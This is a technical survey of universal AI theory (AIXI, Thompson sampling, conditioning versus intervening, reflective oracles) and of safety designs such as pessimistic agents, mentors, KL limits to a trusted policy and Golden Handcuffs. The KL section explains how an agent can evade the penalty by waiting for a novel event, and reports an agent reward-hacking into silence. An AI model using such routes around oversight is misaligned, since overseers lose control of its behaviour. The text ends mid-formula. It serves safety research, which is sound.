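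Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference" prior, under which all policies are equally good over a fixed number of steps, m. Each program for the new machine starts with m extra bits that determine which of the agent's actions to reverse before the old machine receives them. Averaging over all settings of these bits makes the percepts independent of the actions, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. If a learned model imitated this mixture almost perfectly, its errors would break the ties, as in the earlier near-tie example.

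### What remains of the gold standard

Hutter originally claimed that AIXI was universally optimal. Leike and Hutter argue that the known senses in which this is true are either trivial or depend on the choice of universal Turing machine.

The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence scores a policy by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI has the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. Under another prior, its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. Doing nothing scores almost the maximum under some priors.

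A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal, but so is every other policy. Wherever two policies first differ, some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever after one policy's action and 0 forever after any other action, so the other policy can't be at least as good in every environment.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, although they say it may still serve as a gold standard. If so, the standard is only as good as the chosen prior. If a dogmatic mixture keeps AIXI from ever experimenting, an agent using a learned model with η = 0 relative to that mixture would never experiment either. A low η is therefore a reason to expect good behaviour only if the mixture itself leads to good behaviour.

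A designer could restrict the choice to "natural" machines, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural". Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the weights do not converge. Requiring a short translation to and from a reference machine still leaves the designer to choose that machine. Orseau's result would hold even with a perfect definition, because it applies to every universal prior.

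### When no model in the class is right

The convergence result assumes that the true environment is in the mixture. AIXI satisfies this assumption in any computable environment, but a practical model class usually excludes most environments. Veness and colleagues' general bound on squared error still applies, but it is the sum of a fixed term, ln(1/w), and the best model's KL divergence from the truth, which can grow without limit.

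Suppose a lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, but the class contains only two models, one that assigns this reward probability 0.5 and one that assigns it 0.9, each with weight 1/2. In natural-log units, the divergence is 0.082 per pull for the first model and 0.154 for the second, so the weight gradually moves to the first. After 1,000 pulls, the bound on the total squared error is ln 2 + 82.3, or about 83. The actual total is about 80, because a prediction of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 at each pull. The total keeps growing at this rate while the agent becomes practically certain of a false model.

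Experience has made this agent's predictions worse, since with equal weights it initially predicted 0.7, which was exactly right. If we add a second lever with a known reward of 0.6 and the agent plans one step at a time, it starts with the first lever but switches when its estimate falls below 0.6, which happens sooner or later. After that it gets no more evidence about the first lever and loses 0.1 per step on average. The agent that kept paying for useless vaccine doses made a similar mistake, because its model class could not represent the fact that mattered.

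Veness and colleagues also point out that if the mixture predicts the environment poorly, the class contains no good model. Persistent prediction errors are therefore a sign that the class needs changing. However, the agent does not observe errors in its predictions about actions it has stopped taking.

### Fixed weights and continued training

A neural network with fixed parameters can respond to new experience only through the history in its context window. Training prepares it to do this in the kinds of environment it was trained on, but nothing ensures that it will respond sensibly in other kinds, however much evidence the window contains.

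The network also loses evidence once it leaves the window. If an accident happens once in 10,000 steps and the window covers 1,000, the window has a 90% chance of containing no accident. The network can then rely only on what it learned about the danger in training. MC-AIXI also predicts from a limited window, but the counts in its context trees include everything the agent has experienced.

Continued training changes the network's parameters, so it can learn about new kinds of environment and retain what it learns after the evidence has left the window. But if the new data come from the agent's own choices, training tends to correct overestimates but not underestimates. In the earlier example of a safe action and an untried one, an agent whose model overrates the untried action takes it and usually gets nothing, and retraining lowers the prediction. If the model underrates the action, the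 agent never takes it, so further episodes provide no data about it. The network's prediction may still change as it generalises from other data, but it won't necessarily become more accurate.

Retraining helps most with overestimates that lead a planner to choose an action. It also lacks the guarantee of Bayes' rule, because training on recent data can overwrite what the network learned from older data.

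### Environments where mistakes are reversible

Hutter's self-optimizing theorem gives a condition under which an exact Bayesian agent learns to act optimally. If there is a sequence of policies whose value approaches the optimum in every environment in the class, given the history that the agent actually produces, then the agent's value approaches the optimum too.

This condition holds for Markov environments with finitely many states in which the agent can always return to any state, as long as its effective horizon keeps growing. Exploring such an environment to a given level of confidence takes a fixed number of steps. As the horizon grows, these steps take up a shrinking share of it, so the agent eventually gains more reward from exploring than it loses. The agent with the two levers, for example, would try the right lever once its horizon reached 14 steps. If the horizon stays bounded,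 a dogmatic prior can trap the agent even in these environments.

The theorem does not apply to the class of all computable environments. According to the thesis, it has caused a lot of confusion because the original statement was not explicit about which policy produces the history. A Bayesian agent can learn enough from a history produced by a thorough explorer, but its own policy may never produce such a history. Exploring first and then switching to AIXI's policy would work if the agent switched at the right time, but it would need to know the true environment to tell when its value was close enough to the optimum.

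### Thompson sampling

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests adding an exploration method, such as Thompson sampling, to AIXI. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) analyses a version of Thompson sampling for any countable class of environments that contains the true one. The agent picks an environment with probability equal to that environment's current weight, follows the best policy for it for one effective horizon, and then picks again.

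In the two-lever example, the environment where the right lever gives 1 has a weight of 0.1, so the agent acts on it about once in ten picks. The chance that it has not tried the right lever after 50 picks is about 0.5%. If the lever gives nothing, the agent loses 6 points over the ten steps and never tries it again.

Leike and colleagues prove that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, which means that in every environment in the class

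$$\mathbb{E}\big[V_\mu^*(h_t)-V_\mu^{\pi}(h_t)\big]\to 0$$

The difference in the bracket is how far the value of the agent's policy falls below the best value still available after its history. The average shortfall goes to zero, so the chance of a shortfall above any given size also goes to zero. The theorem gives no rate and allows infinitely many serious mistakes. For instance, if the chance of a mistake at step t is 1/t, the agent makes about 14 mistakes on average in the first million steps, and the expected total grows without limit.

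The thesis explains the result intuitively by dividing the environments the agent might pick into three groups. If the picked environment's best policy is also nearly optimal in the true environment, the agent does well. If the picked environment predicts too much reward, the agent gets less than predicted and that environment loses weight. If it predicts too little, following its best policy may reveal nothing, but it loses weight when the agent picks a good environment and gets more reward than it predicted. The true environment keeps enough weight for the agent to continue making good picks.

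This exploration can lose the agent a lot of reward. Suppose one lever always gives 0.999, and of 100 other levers, one gives 1 and the rest give 0, but the agent doesn't know which one gives 1. A Bayesian agent settles for the 0.999 and loses about 0.1 in total over 100 steps. A Thompson sampling agent tries the other levers until it finds the best one, and loses about 50.

In the maze experiments, Thompson sampling usually did worse than the approximate Bayesian agent, despite its stronger guarantee. Each sampled environment placed the dispenser on one tile, so the agent went there and waited, which is a slow way to search a maze. If the tile was more than six steps away, the planner could not find a useful plan. The gap narrowed when Aslanides and colleagues gave both agents the same computing time, because planning with one environment takes less computation than planning with the whole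 mixture.

An agent with a single trained network has no list of environments to sample from. A designer could train several networks and pick one at random, but the proof would not cover this unless the networks behaved like samples from a Bayesian mixture that includes the true environment.

BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, and the threshold falls over time. Under a condition on the horizon, its shortfall from the optimal value, averaged over time, goes to zero. During a burst it ignores reward. Aslanides and colleagues ran an agent that sought only information. The agent walked past the reward dispenser and had covered over 90% of the maze by step 440.

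### Traps

None of these methods makes exploration safe. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. In one environment, the left door leads to a reward of 0 at every step and the right door to a reward of 1. In the other, the doors are swapped. Before choosing, the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in, and afterwards it can't go back. Either choice loses m points over m steps in one of the environments, and flipping a coin gives an expected loss of m/2 in both. No learning algorithm can avoid a loss in both environments, because the evidence arrives only after the irreversible choice.

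To rule out such cases, Leike and colleagues assume that the environment is recoverable. This means that an agent that starts to act optimally after behaving as badly as possible must get almost the same value from then on as one that acted optimally from the start, and the difference must vanish over time. With suitable discounting, the average reward that Thompson sampling loses per step then goes to zero.

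Without this assumption, asymptotic optimality does not protect the agent, because it compares the agent's performance only with the best performance still possible. Behind the wrong door, every action gives 0, so any action there is optimal. Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all the traps, because any of them might contain a hidden reward. BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. To choose the right door reliably, the agent needs information from outside its own trials, for example from a mentor who already knows where the doors lead.

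## What goes wrong when one model predicts both the agent's actions and the world's responses?

A mentor who knows where the doors lead can leave records of good choices. If a sequence model is trained on the whole transcripts, including both actions and percepts, it learns that each action tends to go with facts that the mentor knew but the transcript leaves out. When an agent plans with this model, its own action shifts the predictions just as the mentor's would, even though the agent doesn't know those facts.

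AIXI avoids this mistake because its environments give no probabilities to actions, so choosing an action leaves their weights unchanged.

### Two boxes

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem using an example with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. Transcripts record which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

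A model that learns these transcripts perfectly gives each box a probability of 1/2 and then predicts the prize with certainty. Now an agent that doesn't know the arrangement picks box 1 at random and uses the model to predict what it will find. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the prize is in box 1 is

$$\frac{\tfrac12\times 1}{\tfrac12\times 1+\tfrac12\times 0}=1$$

The factors 1 and 0 are the probabilities that the expert opens box 1 under the two arrangements. They don't apply to the agent, which was equally likely to pick box 1 whether it held the prize or the frog. The true chance of a prize is 1/2.

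The calculation above conditions on the action, which means treating it as something observed. Intervening means setting the action from outside, regardless of what usually determines it, and the notation for this is do(a). If θ stands for the hidden fact, the two predictions of a percept e are

$$P(e\mid a)=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid a)\,P(e\mid\theta,a)\qquad P(e\mid do(a))=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(e\mid\theta,a)$$

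The only difference is that intervening leaves the probabilities of the hidden fact as they were. In the example, the second formula gives 1/2.

If the prize is worth 1, the model overestimates the value of each box by 1/2, so it still ranks them equally. The error affects the agent's choice if the agent can look inside the boxes first for a penalty of 0.1. Looking first is worth 0.9 and opening a box blindly is worth 0.5, but the model estimates the value of the blind choice as 1. The agent therefore opens a box without looking, and gets 0.4 less on average than if it had looked.

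Training on more transcripts of the same kind can't correct the model. The transcripts would look the same if a conjuror moved the prize into whichever box the expert opened, and then the prediction of 1 would be right for the agent too. Ortega and colleagues conclude that predicting the effect of an intervention requires knowing what causes what, which can't be learned from the transcripts alone.

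The two formulas agree if the history already reveals the hidden fact, or if the person acting used only what the transcript records. Suwandi's bounds on planning loss assume the second condition. If the behaviour policy depends only on the recorded history, its probability for an action is the same in every environment and cancels out of Bayes' rule. The expert with the boxes violates this condition, and the usual checks don't reveal it. The expert opens each box half the time, so the coverage ratio appears to be at most 2, and the model's loss on the transcripts is already as low as possible. But η measures the model's gap from the ideal mixture on data from a policy without hidden knowledge. Such a policy would find the frog half the time, and the model gives the frog zero probability, so η is infinite.

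### When failure increases confidence

An agent that conditions on its own actions can become more confident in a bad action over repeated choices. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a game of five levers, in which the best lever gives a reward 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The agent imitates the expert by sampling from the model's prediction of the expert's next action.

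Suppose the agent starts with no idea which lever is best, pulls lever 3, and gets nothing. If it treats its pull as an intervention, the probability that lever 3 is best falls from 0.20 to 0.08. If it instead conditions on the pull, the probability rises to 0.33, because it mistakes its own pull for an expert's choice. An expert is six times as likely to pull a lever if it is the best one, and this outweighs the evidence from the failure, which is only a third as likely on the best lever as on another.

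In one of three 20-round runs with conditioning, the agent pulled the same wrong lever 19 times and collected five rewards. In another it mostly repeated a different wrong lever, and in the third it found the best one. In all three runs with interventions, the agent pulled the best lever in at least four of the last five rounds. This corrected procedure, which uses interventions, is a form of Thompson sampling. Three short runs of each kind are a small sample, but the arithmetic explains the difference in results.

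### Training on the agent's own actions

Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching to train a network to make the corrected predictions. The network predicts the expert's action, then samples its own action, to which the environment responds. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, reveals what they would have done, and the network's loss depends on the probability it gave to that action. The network learns to predict percepts in the ordinary way, from the environment's actual responses. Since its own actions aren't based on hidden knowledge, it learns not to treat them as evidence about the hidden fact.

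This requires an expert who can comment on situations the agent creates. Recorded demonstrations aren't enough, because once the agent's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Switching to another recording that starts with the agent's action doesn't help, since the hidden fact may have been different in that recording. Ortega and colleagues left this problem open and note that it would remain even if the dataset contained every possible transcript.

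A planning agent only needs to predict responses, so it can learn from its own trials without an expert. But the model has to distinguish those trials from the demonstrations. If a tenth of the box transcripts come from people who choose at random, and nothing in the record shows which transcripts are theirs, the best estimate of the probability of a prize is still 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with a small transformer trained on transcripts of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten bits of the code never changed, while the other five varied between games. The experts knew the whole code, but the transcripts didn't state it. The model therefore learned that the lock opens when a player has finished setting the last switches, and it predicted the same after its own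 guesses. The researchers then trained it on its own games, with the failures marked. This corrected its false confidence, and the KL divergence between its predictions of success and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its rate of opening the lock barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the training couldn't supply the missing bits.

### AIXI with a joint mixture

A universal prior includes every computable explanation of the transcript, so one might expect it to overcome the problem. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study an agent with such a prior in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Their agent, joint AIXI, applies Solomonoff's distribution to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, then plans with the resulting predictions of percepts.

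In joint AIXI, an action changes the hypotheses' weights before any percept arrives. If two hypotheses have equal weight, and one gives the agent's action a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1 after the action. The first hypothesis gains weight even if it predicts percepts badly.

The classical guarantee also no longer applies automatically, because it requires the mixture to contain the process that generates the sequence. The sequence now includes the agent's actions, and the calculation that chooses them is harder than anything in the mixture. Wyeth and Hutter therefore ask what happens if an adversary chooses the actions.

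One example is an environment that copies the agent's action as its reward, so action 0 gives a reward of 0 and action 1 gives a reward of 1. Under AIXI's usual mixture, the probability of the observed rewards never falls below this environment's prior weight, whatever the agent does. Under the joint distribution over actions and rewards, some sequence of actions drives that probability to zero. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane construct such a sequence by using the predictor's own probabilities to choose each action, so that the predictor keeps giving the correct reward a probability well below 1. Joint AIXI therefore lacks the lower bound that the classical guarantee depends on, even in this trivial environment.

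Rescaling the predictor's probabilities to add up to one fixes the failure in every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts. The rescaled predictor learns these environments even when the actions are adversarial. Together, the two results imply that the original predictor's probabilities keep adding up to less than one, not that it comes to expect the wrong reward. An agent that treats the missing probability as the probability of death would keep expecting to die. Whether rescaling also works in random environments is an open question.

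The failure may never occur in practice, because no program can generate the adversarial actions and joint AIXI may never choose them. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would learn to behave well in ordinary environments.

### Reflective oracles

An agent can predict its own actions consistently only if its mixture includes the process that chooses them. This seems to lead to a paradox. Suppose a machine queries a perfect predictor about whether the machine will output A or B, and then outputs the other one, so that either prediction is wrong.

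*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the paradox with a hypothetical oracle that can answer at random. A machine can ask the oracle whether a given machine, which may itself consult the oracle, has a probability above or below some threshold of giving a certain output. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability equals the threshold, in which case it may randomise. When the contrary machine asks whether it will output A with probability above 1/2, the oracle says yes or no with equal probability. The machine then outputs A with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle is allowed to randomise.

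The oracle also assigns any missing probability to the possible outputs, so each machine's predictions add up to one. As a result, one predictor in the class of machines that use the oracle gives every sequence at least a fixed share of the probability that any given member of the class gives it. Solomonoff's mixture also belongs to the class it averages over, but its next-symbol predictions are only limit-computable. A machine with the oracle can calculate the reflective predictor's forecasts to any chosen accuracy, so other members of the class can use them.

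*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to solve an old problem in game theory. Each player's beliefs should give some probability to the strategies that the others will adopt, but those strategies depend on the others' beliefs. With a reflective oracle, which can be limit-computable, one class can contain all computable strategies together with the best responses to beliefs about that class. The paper proves that players who use Thompson sampling in any computable game come arbitrarily close to best responses with probability approaching 1, even if they don't know the game's rules.

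Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, shows that a reflective version of Solomonoff's predictor learns the copying rule whatever the actions are. The proof builds a hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and repeats the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. The oracle ensures that the predictor's hypothesis class includes this hypothesis, so the predictor can't do much worse than the hypothesis does. For a rule that takes 100 bits to describe, the total expected squared error is at most about 35, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. The result also covers random rules, while it remains an open question whether the rescaled predictor learns them.

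However, the rule has to hold throughout the sequence. In every expert transcript, the opened box contains the prize, so a predictor that had learned this would still apply it to the agent's first random pick. The oracle fixes the theory of self-prediction, but it doesn't give the agent a way to know which regularities will still hold once it starts choosing. Wyeth and Hutter also note that a reflective AIXI has unlimited computing power, which no trained network has.

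### Predicting one's own actions instead of searching

Self-prediction can also reduce the work of planning. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent, Self-AIXI, that learns a mixture over policies from its own past actions, as well as the usual mixture over environments. It estimates the value of each available action by assuming that it will then act as the policy mixture predicts, and takes the action with the highest value. Expectimax maximizes over actions at every future step, but Self-AIXI does so only at the present step. Its choice is at least as good as its predicted behaviour, so as it learns to predict these choices, it also expects to act better in future.

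Self-AIXI uses one mixture for its own policy and a separate one for the environment, so an action changes its beliefs about its policy but not about the environment. It therefore doesn't treat its choice of a box as evidence about the prize.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected reward under ξ approaches AIXI's on the histories Self-AIXI generates. The proof assumes that the policy mixture includes the agent's own policy, a condition Wyeth and colleagues meet with a reflective oracle. It also assumes that the agent's later choices aren't much worse after actions it avoids than after those it takes, which Catt and colleagues conjecture is usually true.

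A card game from Douglas and colleagues shows why the second assumption matters. A player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Choosing three diamonds gives a reward of 1, starting with a heart gives a reward of 1 half the time, and anything else gives 0. Expectimax values a first diamond at 1 because it assumes the best later choices. An agent that expects to choose its later cards at random values a first diamond at only 1/4, so it plays a heart, worth 1/2. It then gets no direct evidence of how well it would have played after a diamond.

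An agent makes a similar mistake if it uses a model trained on random players to predict what a winner would do, because two thirds of those winners start with a heart. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining on the winning games leads to the best policy, provided every action starts with a nonzero probability. In this game, retraining raises the probability of starting with a diamond from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5.

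In their experiments, Catt and colleagues kept MC-AIXI's sampled search but replaced its random follow-up actions with predictions of the agent's own actions. MC-AIXI and the modified agent each had 10,000 steps of experience and 500 simulations per move. The table gives the average reward per step over the last 2,000 steps.

| Problem | MC-AIXI | With self-prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese Maze | −1.00 | 1.08 |
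| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.50 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker (different reward scale) | 1.98 | 1.93 |

The researchers found no significant difference on the last two problems. The evidence for the other three is weaker than it looks in the table, because each agent had only one run per problem. The original MC-AIXI also earned more in the Cheese Maze than either agent here, with the same number of simulations and a quarter of the experience. It acted mostly at random during training, whereas in the new test the chance of a random action started at 20% and fell to about 3% after 2,000 steps. Self-prediction may therefore have helped mainly where the ordinary agent explored too little. The test also doesn't show how well an agent would do without search.

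### When an action really is evidence

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents that deliberately treat their own actions as evidence. Each hypothesis in their mixture is a whole universe that contains the agent, its surroundings and any other agents. Such an agent can use what it learns about itself to improve its predictions of similar agents.

The main gain is cooperation. Suppose two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If an agent treats its action as an intervention, it holds the other's choice fixed, so defecting always gets it more. If it conditions on its action and expects its copy to choose the same one, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 1. An agent that conditions will cooperate whenever it puts the chance of a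 matching choice above 5/7.

Conditioning on the action gives a false prediction in the two-box game. The expert's choice matched the prize because the expert knew where it was, and that match doesn't hold for an agent who doesn't know. With two copies, the prediction is true because they run the same procedure, so their choices continue to match. Evidential and causal decision theory still disagree about which action is rational. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that, if taken, would be evidence of the best outcome, while causal decision theory counts only what the action causes and recommends defecting.

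The paper proves that these agents eventually play nearly best responses to their own beliefs. It assumes that the mixture gives positive weight to the true universe, including the agents themselves, and again uses reflective oracles to meet this assumption for a universal prior. That prior also favours universes with similar agents, because such universes have shorter descriptions. An agent could therefore overestimate how similar the agents are, and a best response to a mistaken belief can still be a poor choice.

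### Planning with a language model

People write text using knowledge they leave out of it, so a language model used as a world model can make the two-box mistake. Suppose doctors give drug A to patients who look fit and drug B to those who look frail, but their notes don't mention fitness. Half the patients are fit. Drug A cures 90% of fit patients and 40% of frail ones, while drug B cures 70% of both. In the notes, 90% of patients on A recover and 70% of those on B, so a model that predicts the notes perfectly ranks A first. An agent that sees only the notes and gives everyone A will cure 65% of patients, but it would cure 70% by giving everyone B.

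The mistake shrinks if the notes reveal fitness in some other way. Ortega and colleagues expect little difference between conditioning and intervening when the observations are informative about the hidden facts. A language model's own text can also distort its later predictions. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model without enough information to identify a paper's author generates the guess "Maxwell", then treats the name as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper.

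Suwandi cites Wyeth and Hutter's results as a warning about models trained on whole transcripts. A model that learns to predict actions and responses together may still mispredict the responses to a planner's choices, even if its loss on the action tokens is low. The padlock experiment confirms the mechanism in a small transformer but doesn't show how large the effect is in a full-scale language model. Douglas and colleagues name that as the next thing to test. Researchers could measure the effect by comparing the model's predictions with the results of randomly assigned actions. In the two-drug example, random assignment would show a 65% recovery rate for A, while the model predicts 90%.

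## Can an agent be designed to act well with an imperfect model?

Random assignment can show that a model is wrong about drug A, but nobody can test every plan in advance, and some plans are too dangerous to test. A designer can respond to the remaining errors by changing the decision rule so that the agent doesn't simply choose the plan with the highest value under ρ, or by collecting different data to make the model more accurate in the situations the agent's plans are likely to lead to.

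### Planning for the worst plausible model

A pessimistic agent keeps a set of models that all fit its data. It scores each plan by the lowest value that any of these models predicts, then chooses the plan with the highest score. This counteracts the optimizer's curse, since a plan that looks good only because of one model's error will usually look bad under another.

Suppose three models fit the data almost equally well, and model B fits slightly better than the others.

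| Plan | Model A | Model B | Model C | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| New | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

An agent that plans with model B alone takes the new plan, while a pessimistic agent takes the familiar one. The pessimistic agent does better by 0.28 if model A is right, and worse by 0.38 if model C is right. The data can't settle whether A or C is right, so any rule based on the data risks a loss in one case or the other.

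Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, analyse this rule for an agent that learns from a fixed dataset in a Markov environment. Their algorithm finds the model that fits the data best and keeps every model whose predictions on the data are close to it. Let V with an underline be a policy's lowest value over this set, π̂ the policy that the agent picks, and π* any policy we want to compare it with. If the set contains the true environment μ, then

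$$V_\mu^{\pi^*}-V_\mu^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;V_\mu^{\pi^*}-\underline{V}^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;V_\mu^{\pi^*}-\underline{V}^{\pi^*}$$

The first step holds because the true value of π̂ is at least its lowest value, and the second because no policy has a higher lowest value than π̂. The final expression depends only on how much the models disagree about π*. An ordinary planner's loss also depends on its model's error about the policy it picked, which the data may hardly cover.

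In the example, the pessimistic agent can do at most 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04 worse than the familiar plan, whichever model is right. The guarantee allows a loss of 0.70 relative to the new plan. The data therefore only have to cover one good policy, and recordings of a competent operator may be enough.

With n recorded transitions, a set of N candidate models and a discount factor γ, the loss relative to π* is, with probability 1 − δ, at most of the order of

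$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\ln(N/\delta)}{n}}$$

where C compares the candidate models' squared errors on the histories that π* visits with their squared errors on the data. C can be small even if π* visits new states, provided that any model that is wrong about those states is also wrong about the data. The coverage ratio κ makes no such allowance for generalisation. But the bound requires a lot of data. With γ = 0.99, C = 10, ten million models and δ = 0.01, and with the unspecified constants set to 1, a loss of at most 10 out of a possible 100 takes about 200 million transitions.

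### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

An agent that always avoids unfamiliar plans may never learn that some of them are good. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) leaves exploration to a mentor. The agent is an idealised Bayesian with a prior over a countable class of environments that includes the true one. At each step, it lists environments from most to least probable under its current beliefs until their total probability reaches a fixed threshold s, such as 95%. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across those environments.

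To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one environment and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs. The mentor chooses the action if the mentor would earn more in that environment than the agent's own worst-case value plus a random positive amount, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, the agent learns to favour the first.

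The safety result covers any event E that the models in the class have enough computing time to detect, even if nobody has told the agent that E is bad. For the true environment μ, the class contains a copy that behaves identically until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. The two make the same predictions as long as E has not happened, so experience can't favour one over the other. While the copy is among the environments that the agent considers, a plan whose next action causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then prefers another plan or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

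$$\frac{1-s}{c_E\,w}$$

where w is the prior weight of μ and c with subscript E is the weight of the copy divided by w.

Suppose the copy takes ten more bits to describe than the true environment μ, and we want this probability to be at most 1%. If the weight w of μ is 2⁻²⁰, 1 − s has to be about 10⁻¹¹, so the agent has to take extremely improbable environments into account. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a long period in which the mentor acts, because the evidence from it raises the weight of μ. If that weight reaches 1/2, 1 − s can be about 0.000005. They also mention an earlier experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

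Neither method works directly with a single trained network, because both need a set of models. A low η doesn't supply that set, since Suwandi's bounds limit an average error without showing which other models remain plausible. Cohen and Hutter's agent is tractable only for very simple model classes, so a practical version would have to approximate both the set of models and the mixture.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

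Another way to keep the planner away from the model's mistakes is to limit how far it departs from a policy that people trust. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models that the reinforcement learning step maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the KL divergence of the new policy from the reference. If the reference policy never takes an action, any policy that sometimes takes it has an infinite KL divergence, so any finite limit on the divergence rules out the action.

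In practice, the reference is a model trained to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this removes most of the protection. Suppose people never take an action but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.001. The imitator has a low training loss, because the KL divergence of the people's policy from the imitator is only 0.0014 bits. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because the agent sometimes takes an action they never take.

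The problem is worse for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which has to assign some probability to many different behaviours in new situations. Let E be a simple event that has never happened, such as the first day of a new decade. One hypothesis is that the people being imitated will carry on as before. Another is that they will do so until E and then do whatever maximises the agent's reward. The second takes only Δ more bits to describe, enough to specify E, the reward and a search for good plans. Both fit all the data so far, so the second keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.

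An agent can therefore wait for E and then maximise reward, with a total KL divergence of about Δ bits. Most of the divergence comes at the start, because the imitator's predictions soon shift towards the new behaviour. If Δ is 30, a limit of 0.01 bits per action over 10,000 actions allows 100 bits, more than three times what the agent needs. More recordings of people don't prevent this, because they only rule out events that have already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

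They also tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent plays a teacher, Mixtral plays the student, and the reward is how positive a sentiment classifier rates the student's replies. The agent starts from Mixtral's own predictions, and its total departure from them over a 256-token conversation is limited. With a limit of 20 nats (about 29 bits), the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the classifier scored as neutral, giving a reward of 0.5 each time. The agent used much of its limit in the first few replies, after which staying silent added almost nothing to the total. With a limit of 10 nats, it did the same less consistently.

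In pairwise comparisons of conversations, GPT-3.5 rated the original Mixtral above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total divergence allowed, empty replies were at least as common, even though the average divergence per token was lower. A per-token limit that looks strict can therefore still allow a complete change of behaviour.

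The experiment supports the claim that a small KL allowance is enough to move an imitator into a simple, strange pattern. It is less certain that the agent moved further from real teachers than from Mixtral. Cohen and colleagues think it did, because they doubt that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing, but they didn't measure this. The experiment also doesn't test whether policies with nearly maximal reward are simple, because silence is simple for other reasons.

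A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suspects that such odd conversations would also have odd high-level summaries, though someone would need to test whether a model gives those summaries a low probability. A participant in another LessWrong discussion, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, thinks the penalty mostly keeps individual sentences natural and hardly restricts long-term plans, so a model can still cheat on its task while justifying this in fluent paragraphs. These are informal opinions, but the second fits how the teacher agent used its allowance.

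Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the people it imitates. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the imitator gives them 0.7 and 0.1. The remaining 0.2 is the probability that it asks for help. If the true model of the people is one of the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they do, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the people. The agent needs a person available to help, although the probability of asking shrinks over time. The limit may also rule out much of what a superhuman agent could do. Nobody has a practical way to compute the imitator, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to substitute several trained networks where mistakes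 could be catastrophic.

### Golden Handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make an agent pessimistic without using a separate set of models. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore has little to gain from a change and much to lose.

The agent normally follows the best policy under its universal mixture, but gives control to a mentor for one step whenever the value of that policy is −1 or lower. Values here are weighted averages of future rewards, so they lie between −L and 1. If the agent gives probability p to receiving −L forever, its value is at most

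$$1-(L+1)\,p$$

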